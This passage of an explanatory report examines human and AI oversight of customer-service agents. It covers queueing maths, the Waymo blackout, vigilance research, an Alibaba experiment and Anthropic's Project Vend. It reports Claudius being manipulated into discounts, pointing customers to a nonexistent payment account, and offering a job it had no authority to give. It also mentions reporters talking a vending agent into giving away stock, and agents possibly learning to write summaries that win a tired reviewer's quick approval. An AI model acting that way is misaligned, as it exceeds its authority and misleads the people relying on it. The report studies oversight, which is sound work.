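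P(wait) = B ÷ (S + B), where B = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a) and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

mean wait = P(wait) ÷ (cμ − λ)

Three overseers who each answer 15 requests an hour can answer 45 between them. If 30 requests arrive an hour, a is 2, S is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and B is (8 ÷ 6) × 3 = 4. The probability that a request has to wait is 4/9, and the mean wait is 0.444 ÷ (45 − 30) hours, or about 1.8 minutes.

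| Requests per hour | Share of time each overseer is busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | 1.8 minutes |
| 36 | 80% | 4.3 minutes |
| 40 | 89% | 9.6 minutes |
| 44 | 98% | 57 minutes |

Going from 30 to 44 requests increases the work by less than half but makes the wait about 32 times as long. A fourth overseer would bring the wait back to 1.8 minutes. The company needs that fourth person, although a manager who sees three people busy 98% of the time may think the staffing is right.

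The 57 minutes is a long-run average that would take days of steady demand to reach. Real demand varies within a shift, which can cause long waits sooner. Suppose a team can answer 45 requests an hour and gets 20 an hour for six hours, then 60 an hour for the last two. The average is only 30 an hour, but 120 requests arrive in the last two hours and the team can answer 90 of them. About 30 are still waiting at the end of the shift, and the last customer waits another 40 minutes.

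Even the comfortable case, a steady 30 requests an hour, may be too slow for some products. About 35% of requests would wait longer than 60 seconds, the default limit after which ASAPP's software stops waiting for the overseer.

Waits are also shorter when the overseers share a queue. If each of the three looked after a separate group of conversations and got 10 requests an hour, the mean wait would be 8 minutes instead of 1.8, because one could be overloaded while another had nothing to do.

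### When every agent needs the same fact

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently, but during an outage they don't. In the earlier example, the contact centre handles 400 conversations an hour and the cut cable affects a quarter of them. If the agent follows a rule to ask about local faults after two failed restarts, it sends the overseers 100 nearly identical questions an hour, and they can answer only 45. After 90 minutes about 82 questions are waiting, and a customer who joins the queue at that point waits almost two hours.

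A temporary notice that takes one overseer 10 minutes to write would answer all of these questions. It would also free her colleagues for the cases that differ, such as the customer with the medical alarm. But somebody first has to notice that the questions are alike, which is hard if each overseer sees one ticket at a time. Software that groups waiting questions by district would help. The overseer should confirm the fact with the engineers first, even if a queue is building up.

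### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked so sharply that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

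SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts over 1,500 stalled robotaxis and at least 63 that someone had to retrieve by hand. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the stalls lasted two minutes or more. At least three robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders, which doesn't measure how long the cars waited. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers had to call that hotline 31 times.

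Two months later Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000, or about 43 cars per person, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the staff answer specific requests rather than watch the cars continuously. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds". If it takes 20 seconds, a fan-out of 43 requires each car to drive for at least 14 minutes between questions. If each car asks about a dark traffic signal every two minutes during a blackout, fan-out drops to 7.

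Those intervals are only illustrations, because Waymo keeps its request rates secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo's letter says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers, so a raw count of requests would overstate the staff's workload.

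Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account partly supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages, but it had not adapted them to the size of its fleet.

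Waymo's main remedy was to supply context to every car at once. It paused the service during the blackout, then began a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about regional outages so they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. KQED reports that by a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo had also changed how its operations team responds to power cuts and improved staffing for major incidents. SFCTA also lists more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing problems. Waymo would not tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

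No public evidence shows how the update would perform in another blackout of that size, and it wouldn't prevent every kind of surge. Robotaxis stalled again among the crowds at the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, and some took three to four hours to remove. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California to require companies to adapt routes and service in real time during emergencies.

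Zoox, a competitor, wrote in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will offer fewer taxis, call in more staff or move sessions to another centre if needed. A contact centre could similarly limit how many conversations its agent starts when overseers fall behind, and offer the other customers a callback.

The comparison with text-based service has limits. A car waiting for an answer blocks a road, while a customer waiting in a chat mostly loses their own time. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who treat each car separately may struggle to clear a jam. Conversations don't block one another. But Waymo's staff can often answer from what the car's cameras show, whereas an overseer has to read a conversation and may have to phone an engineer.

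The most important difference is that the cars could detect that the lights were out and so they asked questions, whereas the network appeared healthy to the telecom company's agent. During the outage, the agent might have given several hundred callers useless advice without asking a single question. In that case, an overseer who relied on the queue of questions to alert her would have had no warning.

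Quick answers can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this car did not.

### How attention and skill decline

The calculations so far assume that an overseer is equally alert all day. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump of its hand. They missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half hour.

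People also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of an agent's mistakes as the agent improves. Fewer mistakes get through in total, because the agent makes so many fewer, but the reviewer contributes less.

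Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces more material than anyone can read and asks for approval so often that approval fatigue sets in and people stop looking closely at what they approve. Automation bias also makes them less careful, as does seeing the agent's decision before forming their own view. Meanwhile, the agent does the tasks people used to practise on, so they gradually lose the skill to judge its work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare case it can't handle.

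They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, a tired overseer's quick "yes" counts as a success. The agent may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful checking even less likely.

The best evidence they cite for skill loss comes from medicine. A 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. That is a large drop within a few months, but the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of it.

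Other evidence in the paper is weaker or less relevant. One study measured brain activity in 54 people writing essays. Some accounts of tedious checking come from personal blogs and an anonymous Reddit post. Evidence from contact centres is also thin. TechRadar's *The hidden vigilance tax of AI in customer experience*, by an executive at a customer-service vendor, says that decision fatigue is emerging there but gives no measurements.

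Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas a person must authorise an agent's actions while it is still working. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show how large the decline will be after several years, and nobody has followed overseers for that long.

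The argument applies more strongly to checking than to supplying context. An overseer needs sustained attention to find one wrong refund among 500 correct ones, but not to pass on news of a cut cable, provided the engineer calls to report it. Companies should therefore rely on notifications wherever they can, rather than expect an overseer to notice trouble by watching a screen.

### Breaks, practice and deliberate pauses

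Researchers have tested some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose, though not on overseers of customer-facing agents. The most useful test is a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. Participants flew and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to catch its failures. They caught few in the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the engines by hand for 10 minutes. After the automation resumed, this group caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had never taken over.

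This supports rotating overseers between supervising the agent and doing its work. In a contact centre, Helen Marsh could spend part of each week taking ordinary refund calls without the agent's help. That would keep up her skill and teach her what customers are complaining about, which she needs to know anyway. The experiment measured effects over minutes, so it doesn't show how much practice would prevent a decline over years.

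Some evidence also supports deliberate pauses. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people a nutrition task and suggestions from an AI system. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

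However, pauses reduce capacity. If writing down her own decision first adds 30 seconds to each four-minute request, an overseer answers about 13 an hour instead of 15. For a team of three that receives 36 requests an hour, the average wait rises from 4.3 minutes to about 12. The company should therefore reserve this step for large refunds or unusual cases.

Experiments on sustained attention suggest that rest restores performance better than switching to another task. But if one of three overseers takes a break when 30 requests an hour are arriving, the other two can answer at most 30 an hour, so a queue is likely to build until she returns. The company needs enough staff to cover breaks, or people will skip them.

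Waymo's letter describes several such measures. Shifts overlap by an hour, and all staff retrain every six months. Tired staff can log out at any time, and the software gives their work to somebody else. Staff who make a mistake lose their certification at once and must retrain, which may encourage care but could also discourage people from reporting their own errors. The company gives no results for any of these measures.

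Mitchell and colleagues describe some of their proposals as new, such as checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. They cite no tests of that proposal.

### Telling a good agent from an inattentive overseer

A company can have an overseer on every shift and still get only nominal oversight, where a person approves everything without really checking. A low override rate may be a sign of this. IMDA also suggests watching for very quick reviews, which may signal automation bias or fatigue, and for overseers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

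These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because the override rate depends on both the agent's mistakes and the overseer's attention. Very different combinations of the two can produce the same rate. In this invented example, two overseers each review 1,000 refunds.

| | Good agent, attentive overseer | Poor agent, inattentive overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds proposed | 10 | 90 |
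| Wrong refunds caught | 9 | 9 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Wrong refunds paid | 1 | 81 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | 18 | 2 |

A short response time is just as ambiguous. It may mean the overseer has stopped reading, or that she is experienced and the case is simple. Mitchell and colleagues suggest more informative comparisons, such as whether reviews take longer when cases are more complex, and whether they get shorter over time while the approval rate stays the same. Comparisons between people also need care, since Colin Reid may override more than Marsh because the evening shift gets harder cases.

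The company can tell the two situations apart by planting errors and measuring the share that the overseer catches, as the last row of the table shows. Dividing the override rate by that share gives a rough estimate of the agent's real error rate, which is 0.9% ÷ 0.9 = 1% in the first case and 0.9% ÷ 0.1 = 9% in the second. The estimate assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and that the overseer rejects only refunds that are wrong.

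Airport security has long used this method. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners afterwards whether they missed one. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied the resulting data in 2005 and concluded that judging an individual screener requires many results and a large, representative library of threimages. Otherwise the score may depend on which images that person happened to get. This supports using planted errors to measure attention, but spotting a knife in an X-ray and spotting a wrong refund are different skills.

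Small samples are a problem in contact centres too. An overseer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a true catch rate between about 70% and 97%. That is enough to tell her apart from someone who catches 2. But to distinguish reliably between people who catch 90% and 80%, a company would need about 200 planted errors per person, which is probably more than it should give busy staff.

The tests must not harm customers. Planted refunds should belong to invented accounts, and the software should block payment even if the overseer approves. The planted errors should also vary, because staff soon learn to recognise a fictional customer who always asks for $199. The company should tell overseers that tests exist and respond to a missed one with a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people will adjust to whatever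 the company measures. If Marsh's appraisal depended on her override rate, she could raise that rate by rejecting a few harmless refunds each day.

Planted errors of this kind test whether an overseer checks the agent's work, but not whether she can supply a missing fact. To test that, the company could have an engineer report an invented outage in a test district one evening, then measure how long a notice takes to reach a copy of the agent that no customer can use. If no notice arrives, the engineer may not have known whom to call, or Marsh may not have been able to publish it.

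## Does human supervision improve results for customers?

Planted errors can show whether an overseer is paying attention, but a company also needs to know whether her supervision helps customers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field experiment on this question, run in August 2024 at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The experiment compared workers who supervised an agent with workers who handled the same kinds of chat themselves. The supervised agent was faster but got lower ratings, and having workers take over from the agent worked much better for some problems than for others.

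### How Alibaba ran the experiment

Taobao, Alibaba's main marketplace, used about 38,000 customer service workers. They worked remotely, and those in the experiment typically chatted with three customers at once. In May 2024 the company developed an agent that could identify a customer's problem, ask follow-up questions and carry out the workers' standard procedures. It handled only standardised problems, which made up less than a tenth of all chats.

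Each of the agent's chats had a worker responsible for completing it. She could watch the chat on a special screen and take over at any time. Because she couldn't watch everything, two programs also monitored the chats, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests beyond the agent's abilities. When either program raised an alert, the worker took over and finished the chat. Wang and colleagues don't describe any way for her to give the agent a fact and let it continue.

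Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the 647 workers to supervise the agent alongside their ordinary chats. The other 345 handled everything themselves, including problems that the agent could have taken. The data cover 680,676 chats and three outcomes: how long the chat lasted, whether the customer came back about the same issue within seven days, and the customer's rating from one to five. Customers came back after 43% of chats and rated 17% of them.

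The estimate compares how the two groups changed after the agent arrived on 15 August:

effect = (supervisors after − supervisors before) − (other workers after − other workers before)

For example, if the supervisors' average rating fell from 3.5 to 3.3 while the other workers' rose from 3.5 to 3.6, the effect would be −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. The full calculation also adjusts for differences between workers and between days, and for the previous day's workload and mix of customers.

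| Chats | Share of all chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the agent | 5.8% | −16.8% | +2.3 points (not significant) | −0.412 |
| Needing a person | 94.2% | −1.8% | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.091 |
| All | 100% | −3.2% | +0.3 points (not significant) | +0.055 (not significant) |

The 0.412 fall in ratings is fairly large, given an average of 3.57. The change in repeat contacts was not statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The agent probably didn't reduce repeat contacts, and it may have increased them slightly.

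The percentages for duration are approximate. The study reported changes in the logarithm of duration as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. A change of −0.168 multiplies the duration by e^(−0.168) = 0.845, so the exact fall is 15.5%.

### Why the supervisors' other customers were happier

The supervisors' ratings rose by 0.091 in the chats they handled themselves, which made up 94.2% of the total. Ratings fell by 0.412 in the agent's chats, which made up the other 5.8%. Together these imply an overall rise of about 0.06 (0.942 × 0.091 − 0.058 × 0.412), close to the measured figure for all chats. The title of *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, a summary from the Tuck School of Business at a co-author's university, therefore fits the agent's chats better than the whole operation.

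Wang and colleagues think that the agent freed the supervisors to concentrate on customers who needed a person. While handling one of these customers' chats, supervisors switched away from it 0.15 fewer times and spent six seconds less than the usual 213 on other chats. These changes are consistent with that explanation but small. Each supervisor had only about 38 agent chats in 17 days, so it is rather surprising that the ratings of all their other chats improved.

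Pay may have contributed. Workers earned an amount per ordinary chat, multiplied by a quality bonus, but the paper mentions only payment by volume for chats suited to the agent, whoever did the work. If the bonus didn't apply to those chats, supervisors had a financial reason to favour their own customers.

### What happened after a takeover

The agent took part in 11,507 of the supervisors' chats. For 11,069 of them, Wang and colleagues found a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone. They matched chats on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's record, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was. The table compares each kind of agent chat with its matches and gives the duration both as the study reports it and after the exact conversion.

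| How the agent's chat went | Share | Duration, as reported | Duration, exact | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: software detected a request beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Emotional escalation: software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Supervisor took over before any alert | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
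| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |

People took over and finished almost two-thirds of the chats that the agent started. Takeovers worked well for technical problems. Customers with these problems gave about the same ratings as customers who had a person helping them from the start, and they were no more likely to come back, but their chats took about a fifth longer.

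One chat in the study shows how a supervisor can correct an agent's mistake. A customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The agent followed its procedure, checked only whether the refund had gone through, and replied that there was no problem. A worker then took over, checked the amount and found that a service fee was missing from the refund request. She refunded the rest, and the customer thanked her.

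Roughly two-thirds of the fall in ratings came from chats that the agent finished alone. Multiplying each group's share of chats by its change in rating gives −0.30 for chats without an escalation, −0.08 for emotional escalations, almost nothing for technical escalations and −0.06 for supervisors' own takeovers. These add up to about −0.45, close to the −0.412 measured earlier. Customers whose chats the agent finished alone did not come back more often, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent's way of communicating lowered the ratings. If they are right, a supervisor who supplied missing facts would not have improved those ratings much.

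### Why late takeovers failed

The software usually detected frustration late in a chat, after several useless exchanges. Technical alerts and takeovers that supervisors started themselves came much earlier, when customers were only moderately annoyed. A worker who arrived late had to solve the original problem for a customer already angry about the previous attempts.

Workers also put less effort into these chats. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. They asked fewer useful questions, offered less specific solutions, and took the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with 57%. Their empathy scores were about the same. A language model scored the messages, and its scores agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 500. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to learned helplessness, a psychological theory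 that people stop trying when they expect nothing they do to help.

This explanation is plausible, but the reduction in effort was fairly modest. Workers accounted for 43% of the exchanges in emotional escalations and 65% in technical ones. Much of that gap exists because workers joined the emotional escalations later. Angry customers may also have left before the worker could write more. The researchers did not ask workers what they were thinking.

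Supervisors who took over before an alert got better results. Their customers were 3.2 percentage points less likely to come back than customers in the matched chats, while customers in emotional escalations were 6 points more likely. This 9.2-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in ratings is much less certain because it is based on 418 ratings for early takeovers and 446 for emotional escalations, including the matched chats. If the two sets of estimates are independent, its margin of error includes zero. Supervisors may also have picked chats they thought they could save.

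Matching has a further weakness, because Wang and colleagues sorted the agent's chats by how they turned out but matched them on how they began. Every agent chat in the emotional group had a customer who became frustrated, whereas many of the matched customers presumably stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have been frustrated with a person too, so the fall of 0.928 probably exaggerates the harm from the agent. For chats without an escalation, the comparison probably understates the harm, because those chats went smoothly and still got much lower ratings than a mixed group of human chats.

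The results still give a company good reason to trigger takeovers earlier. By the time a customer uses angry language, the agent has already failed several times. A second request for the same information, or a customer saying the answer is wrong, would be an earlier signal, though the experiment didn't test either.

### Dedicated or mixed supervisors

Alibaba's supervisors watched the agent's chats, stepping in when necessary, and also handled their own customers from start to finish. Wang and colleagues ask whether a company should give these two jobs to different people. Supervisors with no customers of their own could notice frustration sooner and might be more willing to take over. Separating the jobs would be most useful where customers are often upset or delays are expensive.

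The authors see two main drawbacks to using dedicated supervisors. These workers would gradually lose touch with customers' problems and forget how to solve them. They would also spend their days with customers the agent had already failed to help, which could exhaust them emotionally. Jobs that mix supervision with direct customer service avoid some of this and keep the benefit to the supervisors' other customers, but a worker in the middle of another chat may take over too late. Better monitoring software could reduce that delay.

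Wang and colleagues conclude that neither dedicated supervisors nor mixed jobs are better in every respect. The experiment included only mixed jobs, so the case for dedicated supervisors is inferred from the results, not tested directly. The workload was also too light to settle the question. With two or three agent chats per working day, supervisors got little practice and never had to watch dozens at once.

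Mixed jobs during the day seem better for an overseer who supplies facts, because they would keep her in touch with customers' problems. But if Helen Marsh is taking a refund call when the payments engineer rings about duplicate refunds, somebody else must answer, so every shift needs one person free for urgent messages.

### No unsupervised agent to compare with

Alibaba compared a supervised agent with people working alone, but not with an unsupervised agent, so the experiment can't measure what supervision added. Service after late takeovers still fell short of the human standard, but the same customers might have been even less happy if nobody had taken over. Supervision almost certainly helped with technical escalations, because the agent couldn't handle those requests.

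The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of context. A worker who took over brought knowledge, a different style and the ability to use her own judgement, and the study can't separate their effects. To do so, a company would need another group whose supervisors could give the agent facts without taking over. The agent was also an early one. Current models are far more capable and would probably need fewer technical takeovers, but greater capability may not help them know about an unrecorded outage.

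More recent company data doesn't fill this gap. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five support agents at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. The agents pass a conversation to staff when a request falls outside their procedures, data is missing or confidence in the answer is low. The researchers tested new versions against old ones with real customers, using Net Promoter Score, which is based on how likely customers say they are to recommend the company. All five agents improved, but they still scored between 1.1 and 23.6 points below expert staff.

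The gap was widest for debt, where customers need both careful arithmetic and tact. The bank measures its agents and staff separately, so the staff's scores cover only the conversations that reach them, probably including many of the hardest. On equally difficult conversations, the agents might be further behind. Gupta and colleagues also point out that a company can raise its agent's score by passing difficult or frustrated customers to people. The card-delivery agent gained a feature that detects frustration and hands over early, but the bank doesn't report the feature's effect separately.

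*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate Alibaba experiment in which people handled the whole conversation. Randomly chosen workers received an AI assistant that they could use or ignore. Chats became faster and ratings rose, while repeat contacts did not change significantly. Weaker workers benefited most, but the best workers got lower ratings and more repeat contacts, apparently because the assistant interrupted their conversations. This suggests that AI doesn't have to lower ratings when a person handles the conversation, though the chats and software differed too much for a direct comparison with the supervised agent.

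### What people supplied in Project Vend

Project Vend, a shop that Anthropic let its Claude model run, has no control group but shows in more detail what people do for an agent. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

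The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told people to pay into an account that did not exist. Customers sometimes supplied the facts it needed. One pointed out that it was charging $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, but Claudius did not change its approach. Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they made up almost all of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

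The agent apparently understood the second correction, but the correction failed because it had no lasting effect. Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase. If a fact will still matter next week, somebody should put it in the instructions or build it into the procedure so the agent receives it every time.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, so nobody had to tell it when a price was below cost. It also had customer records, reminders, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. It had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts this requirement among the most effective changes and compares such procedures to institutional memory. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's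 AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the company's chart appears to show steady weekly profits from October 2025.

The improvement can't be credited to any one change, because the models, instructions and tools all changed, and customers were growing tired of asking for discounts. People also still delivered and shelved the goods, and Claudius had to check with a person before every purchase because it couldn't access a payment interface.

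Employees also stopped several bad decisions. Claudius was ready to agree a price for a large quantity of onions months before delivery, until an employee explained that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius could have looked up the law and the minimum wage, so a checkpoint for contracts and hiring would have been a better remedy than a daily briefing.

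Andon Labs has since tried harder jobs. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June 2026 that he didn't think people could run the vending machine much better (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). But when about 25 Fortune journalists tested a similar agent, dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event. In an earlier test, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded a vending agent to give away its whole stock (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

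The company also opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, says that Luna approves stock orders and staff schedules without asking anyone, and reports broken tools to a human "Board". The founders still supervise the shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) quotes them as saying that they monitor every interaction.

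Human monitoring mattered when an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts at a shop managed by Luna, an AI agent. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The instruction was useful because it made Luna look for information it already had. By mid-August the shop had not made a profit.

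### AI systems as supervisors

If supervision is expensive, a company may want another AI system to do it. Anthropic tried this in the second phase of Project Vend by giving Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved.

But the manager was a poor check on the agent. It refused more than a hundred requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both gave up all the revenue from a sale. The manager also welcomed the illegal onion contract. Anthropic notes that the two agents used the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, and it suspects that the shop may have made money despite the manager. Most of the useful constraints came from the tools and procedures.

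An AI supervisor can also notice a problem and have no way to act on it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model judged the agent's conversations in testing, and people then thoroughly reviewed the same ones. In one batch, the automated check caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, while people confirmed 23 defects.

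The judge often detected the defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in the customer's basket or in confirming the order. But it could score only three things: whether the agent understood the request, used the brand's tone, and personalised the reply. It recorded 113 of the 114 faults under the brand's tone. The final pass-or-fail check ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A duty manager without a login is in much the same position when they notice duplicate refunds but cannot stop them.

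Zhang and colleagues also found that problems were harder to catch when they developed over several messages. The judge recognised a reply in the wrong language fairly easily, but it was less reliable when a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then confirmed an order that already contained dairy, because the danger came from the combination. The study covers one company's product and mostly one way of connecting the judge, so another design could do considerably better. The researchers still recommend automated judging as a minimum check alongside human review.

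Nubank's experience suggests that careful prompt design improves an AI judge. With a simple prompt, the judge agreed with the bank's analysts 58% of the time on whether Nubank's card-delivery agent had checked the delivery data properly. After the bank refined the prompt using the analysts' explanations, agreement rose to 73%. A judge at that level is useful for comparing versions of an agent over many conversations, but it should not approve individual refunds by itself because it disagrees with the analysts on about one conversation in four.

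AI monitors seem better suited to alerting people than to replacing them. A monitor that reads every conversation could spot a cluster of calls from one district, but its alert would still need to reach someone who can ask the engineers what caused it.
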